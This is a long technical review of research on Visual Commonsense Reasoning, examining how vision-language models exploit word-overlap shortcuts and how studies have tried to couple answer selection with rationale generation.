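This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why rationales are easier to pick than answers without the picture. The penalty for similarity was a tenth as strong for rationales as for answers. The amount of text may matter more, because more text gives more chances for a match. When a model picks a rationale, it compares about 14 words of question and answer with about 16 words of rationale, while for an answer it compares about 7 words of question with about 8 words of answer.

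BERT also seems to have learned much of the pattern from VCR itself. When Zellers and colleagues trained it on 9,848 examples instead of 212,923, its text-only scores fell from 53.8% to 39.9% on answers and from 64.1% to 50.9% on rationales. It still picked the right rationale about half the time without the image.

A program can exploit the word overlap between question and answer without training. Wang and colleagues counted how many sequences of one to three words each option shares with the question. The correct answer shared the most in 66.3% of items, and a wrong answer did in 29.2%. Always choosing the option with the most overlap therefore beats R2C, which used the image and scored 63.8%. It also beats BERT's text-only score by more than 12 points, which is odd, since BERT received the same words. Either BERT didn't fully learn the rule, or the two papers treated the person tags differently.

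Models don't necessarily depend on a clue just because it works well. Wang and colleagues also selected about 2,700 items whose right and wrong answers had similar overlap, and which models given only part of the input could not answer confidently. The overlap rule's accuracy fell to 48.7% on these items. Three models pre-trained on captioned images fell much less: VL-BERT from 75.5% to 72.8%, UNITER from 76.7% to 75.0% and VILLA from 78.3% to 76.7%. These models evidently had other ways of finding the answer. The test covered only answers, so we can't infer from it whether rationale models would also lose so little accuracy.

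### Without the question

Li and colleagues removed the question but kept the image, so the rationale model had to rely on the image and the gold answer. They tested R2C and two later VCR models, HGL, which links words and image regions in graphs, and CCN, whose design is loosely based on connections between neurons. They also measured how much of each model's attention to the query fell on the answer rather than the question.

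| Model | QA→R with the question | QA→R without it | Median share of attention on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2C | 67.2 | 66.3 | 0.78 |
| HGL | 70.6 | 69.8 | 0.72 |
| CCN | 70.5 | 70.4 | 0.86 |

None of the three models lost as much as one point without the question. CCN's loss of 0.1 is the least reliable figure, because another comparison in the same paper lists CCN's score with the question as 68.3%. If 68.3% is the right baseline, CCN did better without the question.

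R2C's accuracy fell much further, to 43.5%, when it had neither the question nor the answer, so the gold answer alone recovers nearly all of the loss. This fits the experiment by Ayyubi and colleagues, in which accuracy fell to about chance on items where a random answer replaced the gold one.

Li and colleagues take the small losses as a sign that the models use words shared by the answer and the rationale instead of reasoning. They argue that visual reasoning becomes meaningless without the question. This claim is too strong, because an answer often contains most of what a person would need from the question. In an item that Alberti and colleagues reproduce, the question is what a man was doing before he sat down in his living room. The gold answer is that he was taking a shower, and the gold rationale is that he is still wearing his bathrobe. Someone who saw the picture and knew only the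 answer could have a good reason to pick that rationale.

The question should matter more when the answer is something like "yes, she is", which explains nothing by itself. The small average loss could reflect either good reasoning or word matching. Reporting results for short answers separately from self-contained ones would help to show which.

The question may also be useful despite the small loss, because the question and the answer may contain much of the same information, so that either can stand in for the other. When Kim and colleagues kept the question and removed the answer, their vision-language models still got most of the rationales right. Without scores for the same models with the answer included, we can't tell how much the answer would have helped. Removing the answer also doesn't rule out word matching, because a rationale can share words with the question too.

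The attention figures are weaker evidence. The average question in the validation set has 6.63 words and the average answer has 7.65, so attention spread evenly over the words would put about 0.54 on the answer. All three models are well above that, but attention may not show what a model relies on. R2C, for example, processes the question and answer as one sequence before it computes attention, so its representation of each answer word already contains information about the question. Removing the question is a more direct test.

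Shared words can be a useful clue. A good rationale naturally mentions the people and things in the answer, and a person might reasonably use this to rule out options about something else. In the shower example, though, matching words would lead to the wrong choice. One of the wrong rationales mentions that people wear bathrobes before or after a shower, while the gold one doesn't contain the word "shower". To test whether a model relies too heavily on overlap, researchers need items in which the overlap is missing or misleading.

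### Swapping tags and pronouns

Ye and Kovashka created such items by editing the options. They define a shortcut as finding the right option by matching repeated mentions of the same people or things. In one example, the question is what [person1] thinks of [person2]'s dress. Only the correct answer repeats both tags and the word "dress".

They found that the correct option shares the most person and object tags with the query in 67.8% of answer items and 65.2% of rationale items. Ties are probably common, since many options contain only one or two tags, so tags alone may identify the correct option in fewer items than these figures suggest.

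Their first test changes how the options refer to people:

1. In the correct option, person tags become pronouns, so "[person2] is going into the store" becomes "He is going into the store".
2. In the wrong options, pronouns and other people's tags become the tag in the question. "[person1] is going to the bathroom" becomes "[person2] is going to the bathroom".

The correct option keeps its meaning, and Ye and Kovashka assume the wrong ones are usually still wrong, because other people wrote them about other pictures. In this example, R2C switched from the store to the bathroom. The table gives the results for the 16,154 validation items whose questions mention one person. TAB-VCR extends R2C by matching more words to objects in the picture.

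| Model | Q→A, original | Q→A, edited | QA→R, original | QA→R, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2C | 64.5 | 58.5 | 67.8 | 62.0 |
| HGL | 69.8 | 66.1 | 70.8 | 64.5 |
| TAB-VCR | 70.5 | 65.4 | 72.4 | 66.3 |
| B2T2 | 69.9 | 63.3 | 69.1 | 64.9 |

The average loss is a little over five points on both tasks. For the 3,657 items about groups of people, it is about two points on answers and one on rationales. Ye and Kovashka suggest that the workers didn't bother to list everyone in a group, so both right and wrong options tended to use "they".

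The edits reverse the clue from the tags, so a model that relied on tags alone would now choose wrong options and score well below 25%. The four models stayed between 58% and 67% on questions about one person, so tags affect their choices but don't determine most of them. Ye and Kovashka acknowledge that some of the drop in scores may also come from the unfamiliar style of the edited sentences.

### Hiding words

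Their second test hides one word in each option. Ye and Kovashka first trained a B2T2 model, which gives a probability $P(v,q,a)$ that option $a$ fits the picture $v$ and the query $q$. They then tried hiding each word in turn and chose the position $i$ that makes this expression as large as possible:

$$-C\,\log P(v,q,\Psi(a,i)) - (1-C)\,\log\big(1-P(v,q,\Psi(a,i))\big)$$

Here $\Psi(a,i)$ is the option with word $i$ replaced by a mask, and $C$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for a wrong one. The procedure hides the word whose removal lowers the score most if the option is correct, or the word whose removal leaves it with the highest score if the option is wrong. Another version keeps only the one, three or five highest-ranked words and hides the rest.

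| Model and task | All words | One word hidden | One word kept | Three kept | Five kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2C, answers | 63.8 | 49.8 | 51.8 | 65.9 | 67.5 |
| HGL, answers | 69.4 | 54.5 | 51.8 | 68.4 | 71.5 |
| TAB-VCR, answers | 69.9 | 54.9 | 49.6 | 65.1 | 69.7 |
| B2T2, answers | 68.5 | 37.0 | 51.0 | 75.0 | 80.4 |
| R2C, rationales | 67.2 | 47.0 | 31.3 | 44.5 | 55.3 |
| HGL, rationales | 70.6 | 51.6 | 33.7 | 48.8 | 60.2 |
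| TAB-VCR, rationales | 72.2 | 53.9 | 32.6 | 44.5 | 55.7 |
| B2T2, rationales | 68.5 | 34.7 | 28.1 | 37.6 | 54.5 |

B2T2 lost more than 30 points when Ye and Kovashka hid one word in each option, but they had chosen the words using another B2T2 model with different starting values. The other three models give a fairer idea of the effect. They lost 14 to 15 points on answers and 18 to 20 on rationales, which is still a large drop for hiding one word out of sixteen.

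The procedure hid person tags most often (25.7% of the hidden words), followed by the full stop (3.8%), "he", "is" and "they". Ye and Kovashka conclude that models rely on words with little content, and that hiding them doesn't greatly change what the options mean. The full stop supports this, but their own examples are less convincing. In the question about where [person2] is going, the procedure hid "carriage" in the wrong option "[person2] is getting into a carriage", which removed the only reason to reject it. A person tag also has content when several people are in the picture. About 55% of the hidden words were outside the twenty most frequent targets, and many of those presumably had content too.

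The scores with three or five words are weak evidence that models need very little text, because the procedure used the correct answer to rank the words. It kept the words that most favoured the correct option and those that counted most against the wrong ones, which helped the model. R2C did better with three words of each answer than with the whole answer. B2T2, whose twin was used to choose the words, scored 80.4% with five words and 68.5% with all of them, probably because of this selection.

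For rationales, by contrast, all four models lost between 10 and 17 points with five words, less than a third of an average rationale, despite the same help. So one well-chosen gap can mislead rationale models, but they still use more than a handful of words.

### Training with hidden words

Ye and Kovashka also tried to make B2T2 less fragile by hiding random words in the options during training. Hiding many words forces the model to use whatever is left, but it also makes the training examples unlike ordinary items. They therefore started with many hidden words and gradually reduced the number, a method they call curriculum masking:

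$$\text{share hidden} = 0.30 \times e^{-0.00005 \times \text{training steps}}$$

These settings worked best overall. The share of hidden words falls from 30% to about 2.5% over 50,000 steps. The table compares this with other ways of training B2T2 to pick answers.

| Training | Original items | Edited tags, one person | One word hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.5 | 63.3 | 37.0 |
| 5% of words hidden throughout | 69.3 | 63.9 | 48.8 |
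| 30% of words hidden throughout | 64.1 | 56.6 | 47.5 |
| Curriculum masking | 69.9 | 65.9 | 54.5 |
| On items with edited tags | 67.0 | 78.8 | 31.6 |
| On items with the chosen words hidden | 64.4 | 57.3 | 81.4 |

Curriculum masking raised rationale accuracy from 68.5% to 70.6% on the original items, from 64.9% to 66.6% with edited tags, and from 34.7% to 47.9% with a hidden word.

The large recovery on items with a hidden word should be interpreted with some caution. Training on text with gaps should improve a model's accuracy on such items, whether or not its reasoning improves. The hidden words were also chosen to mislead an ordinary B2T2 model, so they are less closely targeted at a model trained in another way. HGL and TAB-VCR, which had no special training, scored 54.5% and 54.9% on the same answers, about the same as B2T2 after curriculum masking. The gain of 2.6 points on edited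 tags is smaller but more informative, since those items contain no gaps.

The last two rows of the table show that B2T2 readily learns a new shortcut. After training on edited tags, it scored 78.8% on edited items, well above its score on ordinary ones. It had presumably learned that the correct option in edited items tends to have a pronoun. Similarly, a model trained on items with a hidden word used that word's position to identify the answer.

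### Simpler questions behind the main one

Another way to find out whether a model understood a scene is to ask it about the details. In *Understanding ME?*, Wang, You and colleagues (2022), six of whom also worked on the 2023 study of overlap, generated about 630,000 simpler multiple-choice questions for the VCR pictures. They took some from captions of the pictures, some from the original questions and answers, and some from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. For a scene in which a boy plays a trombone solo before an audience, a question might be what the boy is in front of, with "people" as the answer.

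The researchers tested three models that had learned to answer ordinary VCR questions.

| Model | VCR answers | Questions about the picture | Questions about the text | Background knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-BERT | 75.5 | 55.0 | 56.2 | 55.8 |
| UNITER | 76.6 | 57.8 | 57.5 | 56.3 |
| VILLA | 78.3 | 58.4 | 61.1 | 56.6 |

All three did about 20 points worse on questions that should have been easier. In a sample of 100 checked items, individual crowd workers chose the right option 89% of the time, so the questions weren't generally unclear.

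Some of the gap comes from the change of format, since the models hadn't trained on questions of this kind and a program had written the options. But unfamiliar wording can't be the whole explanation, because when Wang and colleagues added the simpler questions to VL-BERT's training, its scores on them rose only to between 58.8% and 62.8%. VL-BERT's score on VCR answers also rose by about one point, which suggests that details of the scene helped somewhat with the main questions.

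The paper also reports how often a model answers both the main question and a simpler one correctly. For UNITER on questions about the picture, this is 44.32%, exactly the product of its two separate scores. The other figures for UNITER and VILLA also match such products to within a hundredth of a point. Counting the items one by one would hardly ever give such close matches, so these figures look like products of averages. They don't show how often a model answers the main question correctly and then fails on the details of the same scene, though the averages imply that this happens fairly often. UNITER scores 76.6% on the main questions and 57.8% on the simpler ones, so it must do this on at least 18.8% of the pairs, even if it fails the simpler question every time it fails the main one.

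### Does separate training cause the shortcut?

Li and colleagues blame the split between the two tasks. They argue that the rationale model learns nothing from the answering model, so it has to rely on other clues, such as words that appear in both the answer and the rationale.

But overlap also helps models that pick answers, which have no earlier answering stage to learn from. Ye and Kovashka found matching tags slightly more often in answers than in rationales, and swapping the tags hurt both tasks about equally. The overlap is already in the dataset. People tend to repeat words from a question to give a complete answer, and they write their rationale straight afterwards. A program that reads only text chose the wrong options from those written for other pictures. Wang and colleagues blame this procedure for making the wrong options too different from the right one. *Causal Debiasing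 for Visual Commonsense Reasoning* likewise finds biases in both the text and the pictures, and introduces a separate test set, VCR-OOD, to measure their effect.

Researchers have also reduced the problem without joining the answering and rationale tasks. Curriculum masking helped B2T2. In a 2023 paper, Wang and colleagues trained VL-BERT with new wrong answers and edited pictures, and its score on the items with balanced overlap rose from 72.8% to 76.1%. Its attention also picked out the object most relevant to the question in 58.9% of cases, up from 46.8%.

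The split probably makes the shortcut easier to use for rationales, because it puts the gold answer into the query and a correct rationale is likely to repeat some of that answer's words. But a jointly trained model with the same options and the same reward for picking the gold one could also learn to match words. To measure the split's effect, researchers would have to remove the question or the image from separately and jointly trained versions of the same model and compare how much accuracy each one loses.

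## How can answering and explaining be trained together?

Researchers have tried to connect answering and explaining in VCR by giving the rationale model the system's own answer, training both models to attend to the same objects, having one system generate both the answer and the rationale, and using knowledge distillation, as in ARC. These methods let answering and explaining influence each other during training, but some leave no connection between them afterwards. A rationale can change with the answer only if the rationale model still receives input from the answering model when the finished system runs.

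### Passing on the predicted answer

In 2019, Ayyubi and colleagues connected two copies of R2C's network so that the second chose a rationale using the first's answer instead of the gold answer. They also wanted to use errors in choosing the rationale to train the answering model. This is harder because the system has to pick an answer before it considers the rationales.

If the answering model passes only its most probable answer to the rationale model, it can't learn from the rationale model's mistakes. Networks learn from gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if a parameter changed slightly. Suppose the answering model gives the four answers probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. If a small adjustment changes the top two to 49% and 31%, the model still passes on the first answer, so the rationale model receives the same words and its loss stays the same. The gradient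 is therefore zero. Where two answers tie for the highest probability, the choice jumps from one to the other and there is no gradient.

Ayyubi and colleagues tried four solutions. *Softmax weighting* passes on a blend of all four answers:

$$A_w = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \hat{p}_i\, a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the numerical representation of answer $i$ and $\hat{p}_i$ is its probability. A small change in the probabilities now changes the blend slightly, so the gradient can pass through it. If a larger share of the second answer in the blend would help the rationale model pick the gold rationale, training raises that answer's probability.

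*Gumbel-softmax* also produces a blend, but with random noise $g$ and a temperature $\tau$:

$$\text{weights} = \text{softmax}\big((\hat{p} + g)/\tau\big)$$

The standard version of this method adds noise to the logarithms of the probabilities, so the answer with the largest weight is a random draw according to those probabilities. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight falls on that answer, so the blend resembles a choice of one answer but still has a gradient. Ayyubi and colleagues lowered the temperature from 5 to 1 over ten passes through the data and kept it at 1, where the weight is often still spread over several answers.

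*Sampling* draws a single answer at random and passes that on. Training then minimises the expected loss on the rationale:

$$\text{loss} = \mathbb{E}_{A \sim P(a \mid q, I)}\big[\ell(R \mid q, A, I)\big]$$

Here $q$ is the question, $I$ the image and $R$ the rationale. The gradient is estimated with policy gradient, a reinforcement learning technique that makes an answer more likely if the rationale model did well after receiving it. This technique doesn't need a gradient through the random draw of the answer, but its estimates are noisy. Ayyubi and colleagues suggest that the method did poorly because they were limited to 64 samples per training step. With only four possible answers, though, they could have calculated the expected loss exactly by running the rationale model once for each answer and weighting the four losses by the answers' probabilities.

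The last method scores all sixteen pairs of an answer and a rationale, only one of which is correct, so the model doesn't have to choose an answer before choosing a rationale. It also lets the rationales influence the answer, which the VCR leaderboard's rules forbid.

The table shows the validation scores. For the coupled models, QA→R is the accuracy on rationales when the answer comes from the system itself.

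| Method | Q→A | QA→R | Q→AR |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2C, always given the gold answer | 63.8 | 67.2 | 43.1 |
| Separate models, gold answer 75% of the time | 63.8 | 56.4 | 38.2 |
| Softmax weighting | 63.8 | 61.6 | 39.8 |
| Gumbel-softmax | 64.5 | 61.1 | 40.3 |
| Sampling | 57.2 | 53.2 | 34.4 |
| Sixteen pairs | 61.6 | 13.8 | 8.4 |

Ayyubi and colleagues think it was too hard for the sixteen-pair model to distinguish pairs with the same rationale but different answers. But the model got only 14% of rationales right, and a model that had learned nothing about rationales would get 25%. Either this one had learned to favor wrong rationales or something went wrong in the training or scoring.

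### The cost of withholding the gold answer

With softmax weighting or Gumbel-softmax, accuracy on rationales is about 61%, six points below R2C's. The answering model is wrong on about 36% of the items, and on those the gold rationale justifies an answer it didn't rank first. The drop is smaller than one might expect. If the rationale model got 67.2% right after correct answers and 25% after wrong ones, it would score about 52%.

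The blend probably explains the difference, because it always contains some of the gold answer. In the item about the woman with the dog, R2C gave the gold answer only 14%, but a blend would still include that 14%. Sampling lacks this advantage, and its score of 53.2% is close to the estimate. The rationale model may also have learned to rely more on the picture and the question, since the answers it received in training were unreliable. But if it recovers the gold answer from the blend, it is explaining an answer that the system rejected.

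A lower QA→R score is not necessarily a fault in a coupled model, because a rationale that fits the model's wrong answer counts as a mistake. The joint score avoids this problem, since an item with a wrong answer gets no credit whatever the rationale, but it also fell, from 43.1% to 40.3% at best. The coupled models therefore did worse on rationales even for questions they had answered correctly, perhaps because a blend of answers is a less clear input than a single answer.

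Ayyubi and colleagues considered the comparison with R2C unfair because R2C's rationale model always receives the gold answer. They therefore built a baseline (second row of the table) whose rationale model receives a random answer a quarter of the time. They chose a quarter because the best systems for answering questions about images had reached at most about 75% accuracy.

Gumbel-softmax beat this baseline by 4.7 points on rationales and 2.1 on the joint score, which the paper credits to the gradients between the two models. But the rationale models also received different inputs. A random answer may be unrelated to the answering model's probabilities, whereas a blend reflects them and includes part of the gold answer. A fairer test would give a rationale model the same blend and block the gradients. The gradients did little for answer accuracy, which stayed at 63.8% with softmax weighting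 and rose to 64.5% with Gumbel-softmax.

When Ayyubi and colleagues weighted rationale errors four times as heavily as answer errors, answer accuracy fell from 63.8% to 58.1% with softmax weighting and from 64.5% to 59.3% with Gumbel-softmax. Rationale accuracy rose by 0.6 points in one case and hardly at all in the other. One possible reason is that the blend of answers most useful for choosing a rationale isn't always the one that gives the right answer the most weight.

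In the finished system, the rationale depends on the probabilities of the answers. The system computes the answer first, so rationales can influence answers only during training. The rationale model receives no information about how the answering model arrived at its probabilities. Two answering models with the same probabilities would therefore get the same rationales, even if one relied on word overlap and the other used the picture.

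### Attending to the same objects

In *Learning to Agree on Vision Attention for Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, Li and colleagues proposed GIST, which still gives the rationale model the gold answer but trains the answer and rationale models to attend to the same objects. They argue that people use the same evidence to answer a question and to justify the answer, so a model should too.

GIST needs a single weight for each object. In a simple attention model based on TAB-VCR, each word of the text has an attention weight for each object. A further attention step weights the words, and a weighted sum over the words gives one weight per object. Transformers, the type of network used in BERT and most later models, have a special token that summarises the whole input, so GIST uses the attention from that token to each object.

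Let $c^{A_i}$ be the list of object weights for answer $i$ and $c^{R_j}$ the list for rationale $j$, with a plus sign for the gold option. For answers, the alignment loss is

$$L_A = -\log \frac{e^{\,s(c^{A_+},\,c^{R_+})}}{\sum_{i=1}^{4} e^{\,s(c^{A_i},\,c^{R_+})}}$$

where $s$ measures similarity. This has the same form as the usual loss for picking an answer. It falls when attention for the gold answer becomes more similar to attention for the gold rationale, or when attention for the wrong answers becomes less similar to it. A matching term, $L_R$, compares the four rationales with the gold answer. The total loss is

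$$L = L_{Q \to A} + L_{QA \to R} + \lambda\,(L_A + L_R)$$

with λ setting the strength of the alignment.

Li and colleagues tested two measures of similarity. The dot product is the same sum of products that they used to compare attention in separately trained models. The ranking version compares only the order of the objects, using a score from research on search engines that gives more importance to the top of a list. Ranks cause the same difficulty as picking an answer, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the order unchanged. GIST therefore replaces the rank of object $i$ with a smooth estimate:

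$$\hat{\pi}_i = 1 + \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{e^{-\alpha(c_i - c_j)}}{1 + e^{-\alpha(c_i - c_j)}}$$

With a large enough α, each term is close to 1 if object $j$ has more weight than object $i$ and close to 0 if it has less. The sum therefore roughly counts the objects ranked above $i$.

Both versions improved the joint score on the validation set:

| Model | No alignment | Dot product | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
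| Simple attention | 48.9 | 51.4 | 50.0 |
| VL-BERT | 54.0 | 54.9 | 54.9 |
| UNITER | 57.5 | 58.0 | 58.1 |
| VILLA | 59.5 | 60.2 | 60.1 |

The largest gain was 2.5 points, for the simple attention model, while the transformers gained between 0.5 and 0.9. The larger gain is partly due to a weak starting point, because TAB-VCR itself scored 50.1% on the validation set. On the test set, the simple model with GIST scored 51.4%, against 50.8% for TAB-VCR. UNITER scored 58.8% with GIST and 58.6% without it, a difference of about 50 questions out of 25,263.

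Too much alignment reduced accuracy, which for UNITER happened when λ rose above 0.4. Perhaps choosing an answer and choosing its rationale sometimes require different parts of the picture, for example when the answer mentions a person and the rationale mentions something behind that person.

Even where aligning the two models' attention helps, the gain may have little to do with consistency. The rationale model receives the gold answer during training, so its attention better reflects which objects matter. Training the answering model to match that attention gives it extra guidance about which objects to focus on, which could improve its answers whether or not the rationales describe how the system reached them.

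The similarity between the two models' attention was mostly below 0.2 before alignment, which raised it considerably. But GIST trains the models to increase this similarity, so the rise mainly shows that training worked. A more independent check would be to hide an object and record whether both the answer and the rationale change, much as Wu and Mooney did with LIME for answers.

Alignment is used only during training, because its loss can't be calculated without the gold options. The answering and rationale models share an image encoder, but as in the standard setup, the rationale model isn't told which answer the answering model chose.

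### Writing a rationale from the answering model's features

A system that writes its rationale can, in principle, explain a wrong answer, which is impossible when all four options are about the gold one. Ayyubi, Tanjim and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Rationales in Visual Question Answering*, connected ViLBERT to the text generator GPT-2. ViLBERT produces a representation $E_i$ of the question, the picture and answer $i$ together, and computes the answer's probability $s_i$ from it. GPT-2 receives a weighted sum of the four:

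$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i\, E_i$$

This resembles softmax weighting, but $E_i$ represents more than the words of an answer. GPT-2 has no other access to the picture or the question, so everything it writes about a particular item must come from the representations that also produced the answer. This is still true when the system is used after training.

In one version, the researchers froze ViLBERT and trained only GPT-2. In the other, they trained both models on the sum of the answer and rationale losses. The best joint version, shown in the table, also included a penalty for moving too far from the original ViLBERT's answer probabilities.

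| Measure | ViLBERT frozen | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Answer accuracy | 69.58% | 70.45% |
| BLEU-1 | 8.92 | 11.27 |
| ROUGE-L | 11.28 | 14.15 |
| Similarity in meaning to the gold rationale | 0.57 | 0.60 |

BLEU and ROUGE measure how many words or word sequences a generated text shares with a reference text. Three people also compared rationales for 100 items and preferred the joint version in 69%, 71% and 62% of cases. For a picture of military officers, the joint version wrote that they were wearing military uniforms, while the frozen one wrote about someone called Avon crossing a range to save Osiris. (Training had replaced the person tags with random names.)

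The judges chose the rationale that better explained the correct answer, whichever answer ViLBERT had picked, so their preferences are evidence of plausibility. The frozen version may better show what ViLBERT used to answer, because its representations come from a model trained only to answer. With joint training, the representations can also contain details that help GPT-2 write a rationale but don't affect the answer.

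Word overlap is also a poor measure of explanation quality on VCR. *e-ViL* (Kayser, Camburu and colleagues, 2021) compared automatic scores with human ratings of generated explanations. On VCR, the correlation was 0.038 for BLEU-4 and 0.050 for ROUGE-L, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning, had the highest correlation, at 0.138. VCR rationales are often speculative, so two good ones may have few words in common.

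Kayser and colleagues also tested whether learning to explain improves the answers. Their own model, e-UG, which combines UNITER with GPT-2, scored 69.3% on VCR when trained on answers alone and 69.8% when trained jointly. A difference this small could easily come from chance variation between training runs. A version of Wu and Mooney's model improved much more, from 35.7% to 48.9%, but it started only about 11 points above random guessing.

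Unlike the generator attached to ViLBERT, e-UG's GPT-2 receives the words of the question and the predicted answer as well as UNITER's features, so it could write a convincing explanation from the words alone. In *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, Ambsdorf (2023) removed these extra inputs step by step and compared which parts of the input mattered for the answer and for the explanation. On e-SNLI-VE, where the task is to judge whether a picture supports a sentence, the parts of the text that mattered for each became more similar with every removal, but the parts of the picture did not. On VQA-X, a set of questions about photographs with written explanations, neither became more similar. Forcing the explainer to depend on the answering model may help, but the evidence is mixed.

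### Letting the rationale change the answer

In the systems so far, the rationale comes after the answer and can't affect it, except through training. Dua, Kancheti and Balasubramanian, in *Beyond VQA* (2021), built a system that goes back to the answer. It consists of four LSTMs in a row, which write an answer, a rationale, a refined answer and a refined rationale. Each passes its internal state on to the next. With $F$ for the features of the picture, the question and an optional caption, the probability of all four texts is

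$$P(A_1 \mid F)\,P(R_1 \mid F, A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid F, A_1, R_1)\,P(R_2 \mid F, A_1, R_1, A_2)$$

The training loss is the sum of the four LSTMs' losses. In the finished system, the refined answer $A_2$ can depend on the first rationale $R_1$, but it doesn't have to. Both answers have the same gold target and all four LSTMs receive $F$, so the second answer could just repeat the first.

The first round of refinement raised CIDEr, another measure of word overlap, from 0.314 to 0.455, but a second round lowered it to 0.197. One measure of similarity in meaning barely changed in the first round, from 0.453 to 0.455, so much of the improvement may be in wording. One could test whether the rationale affects the answer by replacing $R_1$ with a rationale from another item and counting how many refined answers change.

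Thirty people also rated generated texts from 1 to 5. For how well they explained the answer, the generated rationales scored 3.46 when raters ignored the picture and question, but 3.04 when raters considered both. Rationales written by people scored 4.13 and 4.05. The generated rationales fitted the answers better than they fitted the pictures, which suggests that a rationale can closely match its answer without being true to the scene.

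### One sequence or two outputs

A simpler design writes the answer and the explanation as one continuous text. Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis (2022), in *NLX-GPT*, trained a small version of GPT-2 to do this from image features and a question. The loss is the same for every word:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

Here $w_t$ is word $t$ and $w_{<t}$ are the words before it. At test time, the explanation depends on the answer because the answer is part of the text that the model continues. Sammani and colleagues argue that the explanation is therefore connected to the reasoning behind the answer.

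But they also point out that the model can explain another system's answer if someone inserts that answer after the question. Such an explanation can't describe the reasoning that produced the answer, which happened in a different system. When the model explains its own answers, it might use some of the internal features that produced them, but the training doesn't require it to.

To test whether explanations support the answers, Sammani and colleagues had a separate language model predict the answer from the question and the explanation. On VQA-X, it was right 77.8% of the time with generated explanations and 86.4% with explanations written by people. This is a useful check of consistency, meaning whether the explanation logically fits the answer, but an explanation invented after the answer could also pass.

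*Generative Visual Commonsense Answering and Explaining with Generative Scene Graph Constructing* applies the same design to VCR. Its system, G2, first generates a scene graph, a list of relations such as "book on bookcase". A language model with about a billion parameters then uses the picture, the question and this list to write an answer, the word "Because" and a rationale. Removing the scene graph lowered BERTScore from 91.1 to 89.9 and CIDEr from 57.7 to 51.7, so the graph seems to help. But it isn't necessarily a record of the reasoning. In one example, G2 answers that a woman is a police officer because of the badge on her uniform, but the graph doesn't include a badge.

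G2's automatic scores cover only explanations whose answers have a BERTScore of at least 0.92 against the gold answer. The e-ViL benchmark likewise scores explanations only when the answer is right, on the simplifying assumption that any explanation of a wrong answer is wrong. Excluding wrong answers makes sense for judging whether a system gives users correct information, but it leaves out cases where a faithful explanation would reveal a mistake.

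Writing the answer and rationale as one text can also make the answers less accurate. Li, Vosselman and Yang, in *Multimodal Rationales for Explainable Visual Question Answering* (2025), compared this approach with one that uses a classifier for answers and a separate GPT-2 generator for rationales. On questions about photographs, accuracy was 70.4% with a single text and 74.8% with the separate design. But a single text doesn't always lower accuracy. NLX-GPT, which also uses one, reached 83.1% on VQA-X, compared with 80.5% for e-UG.

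The full version of the separate design, MRVQA, adds a loss that pulls the internal features of the two parts closer. The paper reports that this loss raised accuracy from 72.3% to 75.0%, but the comparison seems to mix two measures. The same table lists a simpler version at 71.65%. Elsewhere in the paper, that figure is the simpler version's average over question types, and its overall accuracy is 74.81%. If the 72.3% is also an average over question types, the matching figure for the full model is 72.5%, a gain of only 0.2 points. As with GIST, the alignment applies only during training. MRVQA's generator never receives the predicted answer, so it would write the same rationale if the classifier chose a different answer.

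Systems that write an answer and explanation together can still be sensitive to small changes in the input. *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* (Yeh, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a woman skiing downhill. When asked why she is "wearing" goggles, a model answered that they protect her eyes. When "wearing" was changed to "using", it answered "to photograph" and explained that she was using a camera. Each explanation matched its answer, as one would hope from a coupled system, but the second described a camera instead of her goggles.

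Yeh and colleagues also removed objects from pictures, choosing ones mentioned in the explanation but not in the question or answer. The explanations then matched the reference texts less closely, scoring 43.0 ROUGE-L on VQA-X, compared with about 47 under two other attacks on the image. This result is harder to interpret, because a model that correctly stopped mentioning a missing object would also lose points if the reference still mentioned it. It would be better to score each new explanation against the edited picture.

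## How does knowledge distillation tie the answer to its explanation?

ARC, short for Answering and Reasoning Coupling, adds a third model that is used only during training. This model answers the question after receiving the gold rationale, and both the answering model and the rationale model learn to imitate it. Li and colleagues designed ARC to be added to existing VCR models and tested it on five of them. It clearly improved the older models' accuracy but barely improved the strongest model's. It is harder to establish whether the gains come from tying answers to rationales.

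### Learning from a better-informed teacher

In knowledge distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the outputs or internal features of a teacher model. Engineers mostly use it for compression, training a small network to imitate a large one that would be too slow to run in a product. Unlike an ordinary label, which only marks the right option, the teacher's probabilities also show how highly it scored the other options.

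A teacher can also have better information than the student. Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, give the example of a program that must recognise cancer in biopsy images. The training data include an oncologist's report on each image, but the finished program will receive only the image. So a teacher learns to diagnose from the reports, and a student learns to give the same diagnoses from the images. Privileged information is information that is available in training but not afterwards. In ARC, the gold rationale plays the role of the oncologist's report.

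The student minimises a mixture of two losses:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[(1-\lambda)\,\ell(y_i,p_i)+\lambda\,\ell(s_i,p_i)\big]$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct label for example $i$, $p_i$ and $s_i$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the student imitates the teacher.

Privileged information doesn't always help. Lopez-Paz and colleagues simulated four cases, training simple linear classifiers on 200 examples, each described by 50 numbers. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

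| What the teacher receives | Teacher | Student without teacher | Student with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact distance from the boundary between the classes, when the labels contain errors | 96 | 88 | 95 |
| The 50 numbers without the noise in the student's version | 90 | 68 | 70 |
| Only the three numbers that matter, the same three every time | 98 | 89 | 97 |
| Only the three numbers that matter, a different three each time | 96 | 55 | 56 |

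The teacher made no real difference in the last case, which looks most like VCR because a rationale points to different evidence in each picture. The likeness is only partial, because the linear student in that case could not have represented the rule, and VCR models are far more flexible. In a further test on handwritten digits, the teacher helped less as the number of training examples grew. VCR has 212,923 training questions, so a teacher probably wouldn't help much.

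### Why the bridge is a third task

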